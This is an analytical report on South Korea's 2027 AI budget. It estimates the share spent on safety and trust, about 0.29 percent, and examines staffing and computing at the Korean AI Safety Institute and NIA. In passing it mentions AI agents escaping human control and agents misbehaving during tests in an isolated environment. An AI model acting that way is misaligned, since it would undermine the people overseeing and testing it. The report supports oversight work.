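There is a reasonable argument for leaving safety work inside the large programmes. Developers can fix a flaw more easily during training than after release, and they know their model better than an outside laboratory does. A separate safety programme can produce good papers that no developer uses. The government's stated aims also point towards this approach. 장지연 describes plans for technology that detects deepfakes and for systems that stop a model from generating harmful content. A developer would naturally build the second kind into the model.

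The objection is that nobody outside a team can count or protect this work. A team that has to save money can shorten its safety tests without changing the title or total value of its grant. Many laboratories had to save money in 2024. A separate budget line for safety work would probably not have prevented cuts to it, but it would have made any cuts visible.

So far the documents mostly support the objection. They show that NIA tests sovereign models for safety and that the ministry has promised continuous checks, but they give no cost for either, and the test had almost no effect on the competition. There is too little evidence to count any particular part of the 530 billion won as safety spending.

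The ministry could change this without creating a new programme. It already removed Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known AI developers, for missing a minimum standard of independence, even though its benchmark scores were adequate. A similar minimum standard for dangerous capabilities, tested by the Korean AI Safety Institute, would count for much more than a few benchmark points. If the ministry also asked each team to report its spending on safety tests, outsiders could begin to count it.

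서 (2026) reported in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* that experts discussing the third evaluation in September mostly wanted more varied benchmarks and clearer measures of usability, such as response times and running costs. Safety was not the main topic, though Choi Byung-ho of Korea University included security among the qualities a Korean model needs. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested using the Artificial Analysis index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the score, because otherwise the national budget would pay teams to climb a foreign ranking.

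## Calculating the share that reached safety work

The science ministry does not publish how much it spends on safety work inside its large programmes, so the calculation has to start from the money the ministry itself classes as safety. Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained that figure from the ministry and released it on 6 October 2026, the day of the Assembly's audit. 박 reported that the ministry's proposed AI budget for 2027 was 9.4308 trillion won, including 27.4 billion won (about $21 million) for safety and trust and 6.149 trillion won for performance and infrastructure.

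- Safety and trust: 27.4 ÷ 9,430.8 = 0.29 percent
- Performance and infrastructure: 6,149.0 ÷ 9,430.8 = 65.2 percent
- Ratio between them: 6,149.0 ÷ 27.4 = 224 to 1

Lee Ju-hee asked whether the government was only pressing the accelerator on AI, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The planned purchase of 10,000 Vera Rubin chips alone would cost 140 times the safety and trust budget. At the implied price of 385 million won per chip, that entire budget would buy about 71 chips.

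Neither category covers 3.25 trillion won, about a third of the ministry's AI budget. Most of that money probably pays for AI services, adoption and education, since the ministry's headings for those add up to 3.03 trillion won.

The total in these figures is 9.7 billion won higher than the 9.4211 trillion won that the ministry announced in September. The gap is too small to change the share, but it could matter for working out which projects the ministry counted.

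### Working back to 2026 and 2024

The 2026 amounts can be calculated from the ministry's growth rates for 2027. Safety and trust grew by 36 percent, so its 2026 amount was 27.4 billion ÷ 1.36, or about 20.1 billion won. Performance and infrastructure grew by 116 percent, so its 2026 amount was 6.149 trillion ÷ 2.16, or about 2.85 trillion won. The 2026 ratio of performance and infrastructure to safety and trust was therefore about 141 to 1. Safety's share of the ministry AI budget that year was just under 0.4 percent.

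A rough check supports the larger of these amounts. The ministry's headings for top-tier models and the three megaprojects cover roughly the same spending as performance and infrastructure. Those headings totaled 2.91 trillion won in 2026 and 6.39 trillion in the 2027 proposal, an increase of 119 percent.

Safety spending therefore rose by about 7.3 billion won, while its share fell by roughly a quarter. The total ministry AI budget grew by 4.34 trillion won, of which safety received 0.17 percent and performance and infrastructure received 76 percent. To keep its 2026 share, safety would have needed about 37 billion won in 2027, about 10 billion more than proposed.

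For 2024 the ministry's data give only the ratio, 36 to 1. Another Democratic Party lawmaker, Lee Hoon-ki, obtained the ministry's AI totals for earlier years, which 강 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 예산 5조…해킹 대응 예산은 고작 1.6%*, reported as 1.1424 trillion won in 2024 and 3.4147 trillion in 2025. (The 2025 figure must include supplementary spending, because it is larger than the AI budget that the Assembly first passed for the whole government that year.)

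Converting the 2024 ratio into won requires guessing what share of that year's total went to performance and infrastructure. That share was 56 percent in 2026 and 65 percent in the 2027 proposal. If the 2024 share was between those two figures, the safety and trust budget was 18 to 21 billion won.

| Billion won | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry AI budget | 1,142 | 3,415 | 5,094 | 9,431 |
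| Performance and infrastructure | 640 to 745 (assumed) | not found | 2,847 (worked out) | 6,149 |
| Safety and trust | 18 to 21 (worked out) | not found | 20.1 (worked out) | 27.4 |
| Ratio | 36 to 1 | not found | 141 to 1 | 224 to 1 |
| Safety's share | 1.6 to 1.8% | not found | 0.40% | 0.29% |

On these figures, safety spending hardly grew between 2024 and 2026, and may have fallen, while the ministry's AI budget more than quadrupled. If performance and infrastructure took more than about 63 percent of the 2024 total, safety had more money that year than in 2026. If they took only 40 percent, safety had about 13 billion won in 2024, and safety funding grew by more than half over the next two years.

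Safety's share fell between 2024 and 2026 even if the guess is wrong. With a ratio of 36 to 1, the share was higher in 2024 than in 2026 unless performance and infrastructure took less than about 14 percent of the ministry AI budget, which is hard to believe.

Chip purchases explain much of the change in the ratio, but they are hard to compare with research. A government can buy 10,000 chips one year and none the next, and nobody would expect safety spending to rise and fall with them. Without the chips, the ratio is about 38 to 1 for 2026 and 84 to 1 for 2027. Without the chips or the data purchases, it is about 36 to 1 and 55 to 1. Lee Ju-hee's headline ratio exaggerates the shift in the balance of research, but safety spending still fell in 2027 relative to the ministry's other spending on models and technology.

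### Other denominators

The ministry AI budget is the natural denominator because the safety figure comes from the same ministry and data. People who quote a share of "Korea's AI budget" may mean one of the larger totals, and people interested in research may want a smaller one.

| Denominator | 2027 proposal, trillion won | Safety's share in 2026 | Safety's share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry AI budget | 9.43 | 0.40% | 0.29% |
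| Government-wide AI budget | about 16.5 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| AI plus the three megaprojects | 21.3 | 0.19% | 0.13% |
| AI research, all ministries | 4.1 | 0.83% | 0.67% |
| Science ministry's information technology research | 2.08 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Yoo (2026), in *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding in 2027 budget*, reports 67 percent growth in government-wide AI funding. Adding 67 percent to 9.93 trillion won gives 16.6 trillion, which supports the separate estimate of about 16.5 trillion won for the whole government.

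The 21.3 trillion won total is the worst denominator of the five because it includes chip factories and power supplies. More spending on electricity would make AI safety look more neglected, even if its own funding stayed the same.

All the shares in the table count only the science ministry's safety spending. The government-wide shares are therefore minimums, because other ministries and agencies hold about 7.1 trillion won of AI money and some of them, such as the privacy commission, have safety duties. If these other bodies spent on safety at the same rate as the science ministry, they would add about 21 billion won, and the government-wide share would be 0.29 percent, the same as the ministry's. To bring the government-wide share to 1 percent, they would have to spend about 138 billion won, five times what the science ministry spends.

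The research rows, by contrast, treat all 27.4 billion won as research, though probably not all of it is, so their shares are maximums for the science ministry's own work. The row for all ministries' AI research also leaves out any safety research that other ministries fund.

Safety's share rose only in the last row. The ministry's proposed research budget for information and communications technology grew by 23.6 percent, to 2.0755 trillion won, according to 이데일리's *과기정통부, 내년 ICT R&D 23.6% 증액…2조755억 ‘역대 최대’* (2026). The budget for safety and trust grew faster. Safety's share of the ministry's technology research therefore rose, even though its share of AI spending fell. However, the technology research budget also covers work outside AI, and 662.1 billion won of it goes to the three megaprojects.

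### Was there really no safety work in 2023?

The 2023 figure is zero because of how the ministry labelled projects; it was already funding KAIST's explainable AI project. It is therefore safest to start the series in 2024, and percentage growth from 2023 is not meaningful. The later years are comparable only if the ministry applied the label consistently. Because the category was new, officials may have missed projects in 2024 that they included by 2027. In that case, the early share was higher than the data suggest, and the fall was steeper. If officials instead applied the label loosely at first and tightened it later, the fall was smaller.

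A list of the projects behind each year's total would settle this, because someone could then apply one definition to every project from 2023 to 2027 and recalculate the shares. The list would also show how much of the 2027 increase is new work. KAIST's grant was due to end in December 2026 and paid about 2.7 billion won in an average year. If the ministry counted it in the 2026 total, that much of the 2027 safety money only replaces it.

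It is also unclear whether Lee Ju-hee's total includes the 7 billion won for technology against deepfake crime, which the proposal lists outside the AI headings. The ministry may have added that money when it compiled the data, since the extra 9.7 billion won in the total is large enough to contain it. If the ministry did not, adding the 7 billion won raises the safety and trust budget to 34.4 billion won and its share to 0.36 percent.

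### Should cyber defence count?

Whether to count cyber defence as safety work changes the result more than any other choice. According to figures Lee Hoon-ki obtained, spending on preventing and responding to hacking was 79.1 billion won in 2026, four times the safety and trust budget. That was equal to 1.6 percent of the ministry's AI budget, compared with 5.6 percent in 2024. The amount grew by 24.6 percent from 2024 to 2026 but fell by 0.5 percent in the final year. The ministry's total spending on information security was 366.3 billion won in 2026, equal to 7.2 percent of its AI budget, down from 28 percent in 2024.

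These percentages compare the sizes of two budgets. They do not mean that 1.6 percent of the AI money goes to cyber defence, because cyber defence work, such as investigating the theft of a customer database, may have nothing to do with AI.

For 2027 the ministry proposed 70 billion won to help small and medium-sized companies respond to AI-enabled attacks. *중소·중견 AI 보안 예산 500억 확대⋯지원 대상 1만 곳으로* (최 and 서, 2026) describes the largest part, in which the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) would check a company's computers and security arrangements, identify weaknesses, and then help pay for a cloud service from a specialist security firm. The ministry sought 50 billion won for this, with a target of 10,000 companies, or about 5 million won each. The 70 billion already includes this 50 billion, so the two should not be added together.

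| Added to the 27.4 billion won | Total, billion won | Share of the ministry AI budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.4 | 0.29% |
| Small companies' AI threat response | 97.4 | 1.0% |
| The same, plus hacking response at its 2026 level | 176.5 | 1.9% |
| The same, plus the Cyber Shield Dome and data for security AI | 281.5 | 3.0% |

An even wider count would include all information security. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the Assembly's audit that the ministry was expanding its information-protection budget. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 금융권 해킹에 '부처 칸막이' 질타…배경훈 "과기정통부가 대응 주도"* put the increase at 44 percent. If that rate applies to the whole 366.3 billion won, the 2027 amount is about 527 billion. With the safety and trust budget added, the total is 5.9 percent of the ministry AI budget. The same calculation for 2026 gives 7.6 percent, so the share falls even under this very generous definition.

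Some of this money could arguably be included, because criminals who use AI to break into banks are misusing AI, and safety researchers study misuse. The political debate also mixes hacking defence with AI safety. 박 cites both AI-driven hacking and cases of AI agents escaping human control as reasons to spend more on safety, although the safety and trust category does not list hacking defence. Bae gave the 44 percent figure in an exchange about attacks on financial companies, and it does not address Lee Ju-hee's complaint about safety evaluation.

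But most cyber defence protects computers, whatever tool the attacker used. Subscribing to a security service makes a small manufacturer harder to rob without making any AI model safer or better understood. Some of the proposed spending also develops new AI capabilities for defenders, which is closer to performance spending than to safety research. For example, 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"*, reported that the ministry wants a security-specialised model earlier than its planned date of July 2027 because a Korean frontier model will take longer.

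Work on securing AI systems themselves, such as preventing someone from stealing a model, poisoning its training data or hijacking an agent, belongs in a safety count, but the published budget lines do not separate it from ordinary security. A central estimate should therefore leave out cyber defence, and a high estimate should include it.

### Why the "inclusive society" heading is not safety money

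A reader could easily mistake the 1.1707 trillion won under the heading "inclusive AI society" for trust and ethics spending. Counting it would raise the safety share from 0.29 to 12.7 percent, more than 40 times as high.

Most of the heading is education spending, including, as 서 reported, new graduate schools that work with industry on applying AI. The heading also covers a Global AI Hub, where South Korea would work with international organisations on problems such as climate and food. A university might use some of its money for a course on AI ethics, and the hub might one day discuss safety standards, but neither is a stated purpose of the spending. The ministry did not treat the heading as safety either, since its own figure for safety and trust is less than a fortieth as large.

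Inclusion is a reasonable public aim, and unequal access to AI can do harm, but promoting inclusion is different from finding out whether a model discriminates or helps someone build a weapon.

### How much of the money is research

The ministry's definition of safety and trust includes both research and other activities. Developing a better way to detect deceptive behaviour in a model is research, but running an existing test on a new model is closer to inspection, and an impact assessment may be mostly administration. The data that Lee Ju-hee released do not break down the 27.4 billion won by type of activity.

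Only the 15.2 billion won line for AI safety technology development is clearly for research. If the ministry counted all of it as safety and trust, research makes up at least 55 percent of the total. If the total also includes the 7 billion won for deepfake-crime technology, research makes up at least 81 percent.

That would leave between 5.2 and 12.2 billion won for evaluation, red-teaming, ethics, impact assessment and any research under other titles. Wages at the Korean AI Safety Institute would cost about 6 billion won a year for 30 staff on high salaries, which would fit within the higher figure but not the lower one. Some of the institute's money may instead come through ETRI's general funding, which the ministry might not class as safety.

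Research on safety and trust therefore receives between 15.2 and 27.4 billion won, or 0.16 to 0.29 percent of the ministry AI budget. That is 0.37 to 0.67 percent of the 4.1 trillion won that Money Today gives for AI research by all ministries. The lower end of the range is better supported for research in the strict sense.

### Did the Assembly change the safety lines?

The totals the ministry released after the Assembly's vote include no separate amount for safety and trust. 김 reported that the ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won.

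The published total of 9.4 trillion won is rounded, so the actual figure could be anywhere from 9.35 to 9.45 trillion. The Assembly could have doubled the safety and trust budget, or removed it completely, and the total would still round to 9.4 trillion. Doubling it would have raised safety's share only to 0.58 percent.

The ministry's total budget rose by a net 81.5 billion won during the Assembly's review, according to 박. Some of that may have gone to public institutes such as ETRI, whose combined funding rose slightly above the proposed amount, to about 3.2 trillion won. The increase might indirectly help the Korean AI Safety Institute, but it could just as easily pay for battery or chemistry research.

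Cyber defence funding is another possible addition. The ministry had asked for money to run KISA's new centre for managing software vulnerabilities, but the government left it out of the proposal when it ranked its spending priorities. Lee Ju-hee raised the omission at the audit. The government had identified about 1,200 companies in finance, healthcare, energy and other fields where an attack could do wide damage, and Lee wanted it to use powerful AI to check more of them continuously. Bae said the ministry would try to secure the money if the Assembly took an interest. The central safety estimate would not change even if the ministry got the money.

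The ministry was also due to announce AI safety measures in December 2026, 이데일리 reported. The Assembly has already passed the budget, so any new measures would need already approved money or a supplementary budget during 2027. The September proposal is still the best basis for calculating the share. The detailed enacted budget should show whether the Assembly kept the 15.2 billion won line, and the ministry could update the full safety and trust figure on request.

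### The range of estimates

The central estimate uses the ministry's classification, which may miss safety work inside the model and computing programmes. That work would have to be substantial to change the estimate much. Raising the share to 1 percent would take another 67 billion won, or about 1.1 percent of the performance and infrastructure budget, including chips.

The low estimate counts only the named technology line. The high estimate adds the deepfake-crime line and all the cyber-defence items in the earlier table. For hacking response, it uses the 2026 amount because the ministry's 2027 amount is missing. The high estimate is deliberately generous, and most of the money in it would do little for AI safety research.

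| Estimate for 2027 | Billion won | Share of the ministry AI budget | Share of the government-wide AI budget | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15.2 | 0.16% | 0.09% | Only AI safety technology development counts; evaluation, ethics and deepfake work do not |
| Central | 27.4 | 0.29% | 0.17% | The ministry's label is accurate, the Assembly left the amount unchanged, and other ministries spend nothing on safety |
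| High | 288.5 | 3.1% | 1.7% | Deepfake-crime technology is additional; hacking response stays at 79.1 billion won; three new cyber-defence programmes worth 175 billion won count in full |

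## Judging whether the safety money is enough

Safety gets about 0.3 percent of the science ministry's AI budget, but a small share may be enough if the work is cheap. A better way to judge the funding is to ask whether the bodies that receive it can carry out their duties, whether their capacity grows as fast as the models the state is paying for, and whether anyone asked for safety money and didn't get it.

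### Staff and computing at the Korean AI Safety Institute

On 28 September 2026, Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, released staffing data from the science ministry and the Korean AI Safety Institute. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* that six of the seven people in the institute's evaluation office tested models, while the other worked on law and standards. The testers run a model to check whether it can help with hacking or gives out dangerous biological information, and whether a user can get round its safeguards.

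Lee Jeong-heon raised the number again at the Assembly's audit on 20 October and compared it with 200 people in Britain, according to *'더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야* (정, 2026). The two counts cover different things. The British one includes everyone at the UK AI Security Institute, a little over half of whom are technical staff.

| Country | Staff | What the count includes | Planned staff | 2026 budget, billion won |
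|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 | Technical evaluators only | not found | 8.9 |
| Britain | about 200 | All staff, more than 100 of them technical | not found | about 121.6 |
| United States | 34 | "Related" staff, roles not specified | 80 | about 23.2 |
| Japan | 31 | "Related" staff, roles not specified | 60 in 2026, later about 200 | more than 80 |

Counting only technical staff, the ratio is about 17 British employees for each Korean evaluator, not 33. Even 17 may be too high, because some British technical staff probably do research instead of testing models, and the Korean institute may have engineers outside its evaluation office. If the Korean institute has reached the 30 or so employees planned when it opened, the British institute is about seven times as large. The American and Japanese counts, which come from Lee Jeong-heon's office, may include lawyers and managers, so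 the fair Korean number to compare them with is between the six evaluators and the institute's full staff.

The budgets are also less one-sided than the headcounts. Britain spends about 14 times as much on its institute as South Korea does, with an economy roughly twice as large. The United States spends only 2.6 times as much, with an economy more than ten times as large. Relative to national income, the Korean institute is better funded than the American one. But testing whether a model can break into a computer network takes as much work in a small country as in a large one, so this comparison is only limited reassurance that the Korean budget is enough.

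The institute has five GPU servers, two of them rented from a commercial cloud company. Lee Jeong-heon's office argued that this is too little to properly test the largest models, those with a trillion or more *parameters*, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The memory such models need supports the claim. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each need 2 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type from 2023, has 0.64 terabytes, so one copy of the model would need four such servers. Compressing the model to one byte per parameter would halve the memory needed, but the evaluators would then be testing a slightly different model. The type of chip in the institute's servers is not public, and newer chips hold more. The British institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth £1.5 billion.

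More servers would not help the institute much with closed models, which run on their developers' own computers and which it needs permission to test. In an interview by 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, named access to models before release as a main task for the coming years. Companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to run a test, so Kim wants to secure it through diplomacy, new rules and better testing skills. The institute cannot block a release. It gives its findings to companies and the government, which decide whether to launch a model or restrict a dangerous function.

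The institute has produced some results even with six evaluators. Kim Myung-joo said it had carried out a safety evaluation for the sovereign model project, although the project's published scoring does not mention this role. It may have run the safety part of the NIA benchmark or done separate tests that did not count toward the scores. The institute also helped check AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly put them into use, and studied the safety of AI agents with a research body in Singapore.

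The institute's duties are growing, however. On 12 November the ministry and the institute recruited 80 members of the public to report AI errors and dangers. The institute has to verify the reports, use them in its research and pass them to the companies concerned. It also plans to open a website, possibly in early 2027, where anyone can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency. Both could reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but both need people to read the reports.

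Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, accepts that it cannot do every evaluation itself. Testing whether a model helps someone make a dangerous chemical takes different expertise from testing whether it encourages addiction in teenagers. Kim wants specialist companies to do more of this work, with the institute helping them reach an international standard. The state would then need to employ fewer evaluators, but still enough to judge the companies' results.

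### Part-time staff for high-impact AI

The state's data agency, NIA, has a similar problem but a different job. It helps carry out the AI Basic Act's rules on high-impact systems, such as those used in hiring, lending, medicine and education, by advising companies, supporting impact assessments and preparing a system of checks.

All eight NIA employees who handle high-impact AI also have other duties, according to *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* (최, 2026). The agency plans for high-impact AI to take up about 30 percent of their workload. If that share applies equally to all eight, NIA has the equivalent of 2.4 full-time people for rules that cover some of the most consequential uses of AI.

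Kim Seon-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party, who obtained the data, told NIA's audit on 15 October that the rules needed a dedicated team and specialists. Kim Hyung-chul, the agency's head, did not defend the sharing of staff. He acknowledged that staffing had been inadequate and said the agency would consider adding people. The Act had by then been in force for almost nine months, and sharing staff is easier to justify when a law is new and few companies have asked for help.

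### Evaluators and the models the state is paying for

Testing capacity has to grow with the number of models and how hard they are to test. The government is backing several models that will be released to the public or reach a decisive stage within about a year.

| Model or service | Next planned date | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Everyone, from three consortia | Full launch in December 2026 | No result published |
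| Sovereign models, from three teams | Third evaluation in early 2027 | The institute has done an evaluation for the project |
| Security-specialised model | July 2027, possibly earlier | No result published |
| Frontier model | No release date | No testing plan published |

AI for Everyone is the most urgent. When the project began in September, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the three consortia that the service had to be safe and reliable, and that people must be able to use it without worry (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패"*). Bae also asked for a service that would make people say "wow" in December. On 25 November, the full launch was still due before the end of the year (안, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 써본 배경훈 "美 AI 서비스와 경쟁할 수 있겠다"*). The institute has some experience with two of the companies involved, since Kakao worked with it on an earlier check and SK Telecom is in the sovereign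 model project. But checking an earlier model is a poor substitute for testing the finished service, which will include agents as well as a chatbot.

The dates given for the security-specialised model differ. In July, the government planned to launch one for the public sector before the end of 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). In October, Bae described July 2027 as the original date and promised to bring it forward in stages. The two dates may refer to different versions. Either way, a faster schedule leaves less time to test a model built to find weaknesses in computer systems, a skill that attackers also want.

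If each consortium and team is counted separately, the table contains eight systems, more than one per technical evaluator at the institute. Some may share an underlying model, which would reduce the work. The evaluators also test foreign models, and they cannot simply reuse results from abroad, because the same model may behave less safely in Korean than in English.

Agents add to the work of testing each model. An evaluator can test a chatbot with a fixed list of questions, but Kim Myung-joo wants to watch an agent carry out a whole task in a simulated environment. In a hacking test, for example, the agent would have to find a weakness, get into the system and reach a target. These runs take longer, and evaluators have to repeat them because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. Computing costs therefore rise even if the number of models stays the same.

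If each of the institute's five servers holds the usual eight GPUs, the institute has 40 GPUs. That is less than 0.3 percent of the 15,000 with which the ministry plans to start work on a top-level model. Testing needs far less computing than training, but the ministry is buying 10,000 newer chips for 2027 and has announced no comparable increase for the institute. If the institute's budget grew by 36 percent, like the ministry's safety and trust budget, it would reach about 12.1 billion won in 2027. That would pay for some new staff or servers, but would probably be too little to keep up with models from a programme worth more than 4.6 trillion won.

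### The money that the government refused

In the clearest case, the government's 2027 budget proposal left out the money the science ministry had requested to run KISA's new vulnerability centre (안 and 서, 2026, *"AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"*). The amount is not public.

The ministry and KISA already use AI to search for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, commercial software and open-source code. Lee Ju-hee wanted more of these checks, and argued at the audit on 6 October that companies' own inspections could not stop attacks by the most capable AI. Lee also argued that the government should choose which companies to protect based on the damage an attack could cause, regardless of their size.

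Bae blamed tight finances for the omission, but this explanation is weak. The same proposal raised total government spending by 12.8 percent and the ministry's AI spending by about 85 percent, so the government could afford the centre but gave other things priority. It did propose 50 billion won for smaller companies' security, but that money helps companies one at a time, while a weakness found in widely used software can be fixed for everyone who uses it.

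This request was for cyber defence, so it is only weak evidence about AI safety research, whether or not the Assembly later restored the money.

The institute itself has made a request closer to safety research. According to Kim Myung-joo, it has asked the government to build a testing site for Korean companies to share. The site would have no connection to outside networks, so an agent that misbehaved during a test could not damage other systems. The institute would supply the computers and testing tools. In the November interview, Kim did not give a cost or mention a reply from the government, so the request counts as unanswered.

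The most useful evidence would be the science ministry's first request for safety and trust money, which an Assembly member could ask to see. If the science ministry had asked the Ministry of Planning and Budget for, say, 60 billion won and received 27.4 billion, the budget ministry would be the main obstacle. If it had asked for only 27.4 billion, the low figure would reflect the science ministry's own priorities, and pressure on the budget ministry would achieve little.

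### What a ratio of 224 to 1 can show

The ministry plans to spend 224 times as much on performance and infrastructure as on safety and trust. That ratio alone proves little because, as supporters of the AI programme can point out, it compares very expensive chips with fairly cheap staff. The table below illustrates this. It assumes that each additional evaluator costs 200 million won a year, roughly the top of the reported British pay range, excluding computing and office costs.

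| Technical evaluators | Added cost, billion won a year | Same cost in Vera Rubin chips | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, as now | 0 | 0 | 224 to 1 |
| 34, the American count | 5.6 | about 15 | 186 to 1 |
| 100, close to the British technical staff | 18.8 | about 49 | 133 to 1 |

South Korea's AI safety institute could have as many technical staff as Britain's while the country still spent 133 times as much on AI performance as on safety. The institute would then be one of the largest of its kind, but a critic who looked only at the ratio would think the field was badly neglected.

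But the same table makes the shortage of evaluators harder to excuse. The price of chips explains why the performance budget is huge, but not why the institute has six evaluators, since matching the American count would cost about as much as 15 of the 10,000 chips on order.

People who find the ratio useful can point to how it has changed since 2024, when it was 36 to 1. They can also argue that more powerful models need more testing, so safety spending should rise with performance spending, though not necessarily at the same rate. This is a good reason to track the ratio over time, but it doesn't establish what the ratio should be. A target such as 100 to 1 would reward the ministry for delaying chip purchases.

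Software companies object to the chip spending for reasons unrelated to safety, and 김지선 (2026) made their case in *인공지능 예산 유감*. If the government responded by moving money from chips to software, the AI budget might look better balanced even if it paid for no new evaluators.

More money may also fail to produce more staff. The science ministry's understaffed public AI services team selected 11 specialists, but four withdrew, 서 reported. The institute hires through ETRI, so the team's civil-service pay limits may not apply to it, but it competes for the same people. The supply of trained people is also a problem. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI testing company Think for BL, told 김 that the country has training programmes for AI, chips and security but none with a full curriculum in AI trustworthiness. Park's company sells such training, so it would benefit from a state programme.

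Lee Jeong-heon wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over hiring. The change could let the institute offer better pay and would make its funding visible, but the institute would have to pay for administration that ETRI now provides, a significant expense for a body with 8.9 billion won a year. The change seems worthwhile mainly if the institute is going to grow.

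Extra money can also fail to get basic work done, as happened with security at the public research institutes. Lee Hoon-ki told the October audit that the institutes' information security budget had risen by 46.3 percent, yet 91.3 percent of their servers had no antivirus software. Lee accused the institutes of spending the money on other things. Kang Sang-wook, a ministry official, replied that much of the equipment could not easily run such software, which may well be true of specialised laboratory machines.

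### The minister's position and the December plan

Bae generally thinks South Korea must not slow down, because losing the AI race would hurt its industry, economy and national security. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier development so that safety measures could catch up. Bae, the minister, answered four days later in a social media post, writing that slowing down is a different matter for a country trying to catch up than for one in the lead (안세준, 2026).

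In the same post, Bae called for working brakes and for safety technology and rules to develop faster alongside AI. Someone can accept Bae's whole case for speed and still conclude that six evaluators and five servers fall short of the safety work it calls for. Three weeks later, Lee Ju-hee used the minister's driving metaphor to criticize the ministry in a question about the accelerator.

The ministry answered the criticism at the October audit mainly by promising safety measures in December, according to 이데일리. It was already preparing a comprehensive plan, provisionally titled "National AI Safety Ecosystem Master Plan". 김미정 (2026), in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*, described a working group of about 25 people from government, Korean and foreign AI companies, industry associations, and technical and legal experts. The institute and NIA are both members. The group began work in October on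 three draft strategies: a national system for managing AI safety, stronger capacity to deal with the most advanced AI, and safer AI in daily life.

Lee Jin-su, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, said the country now needed a stronger national response to advanced AI, which comes close to conceding the critics' point about capacity. But the September announcement included no money for the plan, and the ministry does not appear to have published the plan by 5 December, three days after the Assembly passed the 2027 budget.

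Some safety measures would cost the state little. At a ministry meeting on 25 November, Yoon Hye-sun, a law professor at Hanyang University, proposed licences for AI researchers and developers, and liability insurance for harm caused by AI that acts on its own. Giving the institute a legal right to test models before release would also cost little, and would deal with the access problem Kim Myung-joo described. The institute would still need staff and computers to run the tests, so the plan's staffing target and its allocation of GPUs for testing will matter more than the number of measures it lists.
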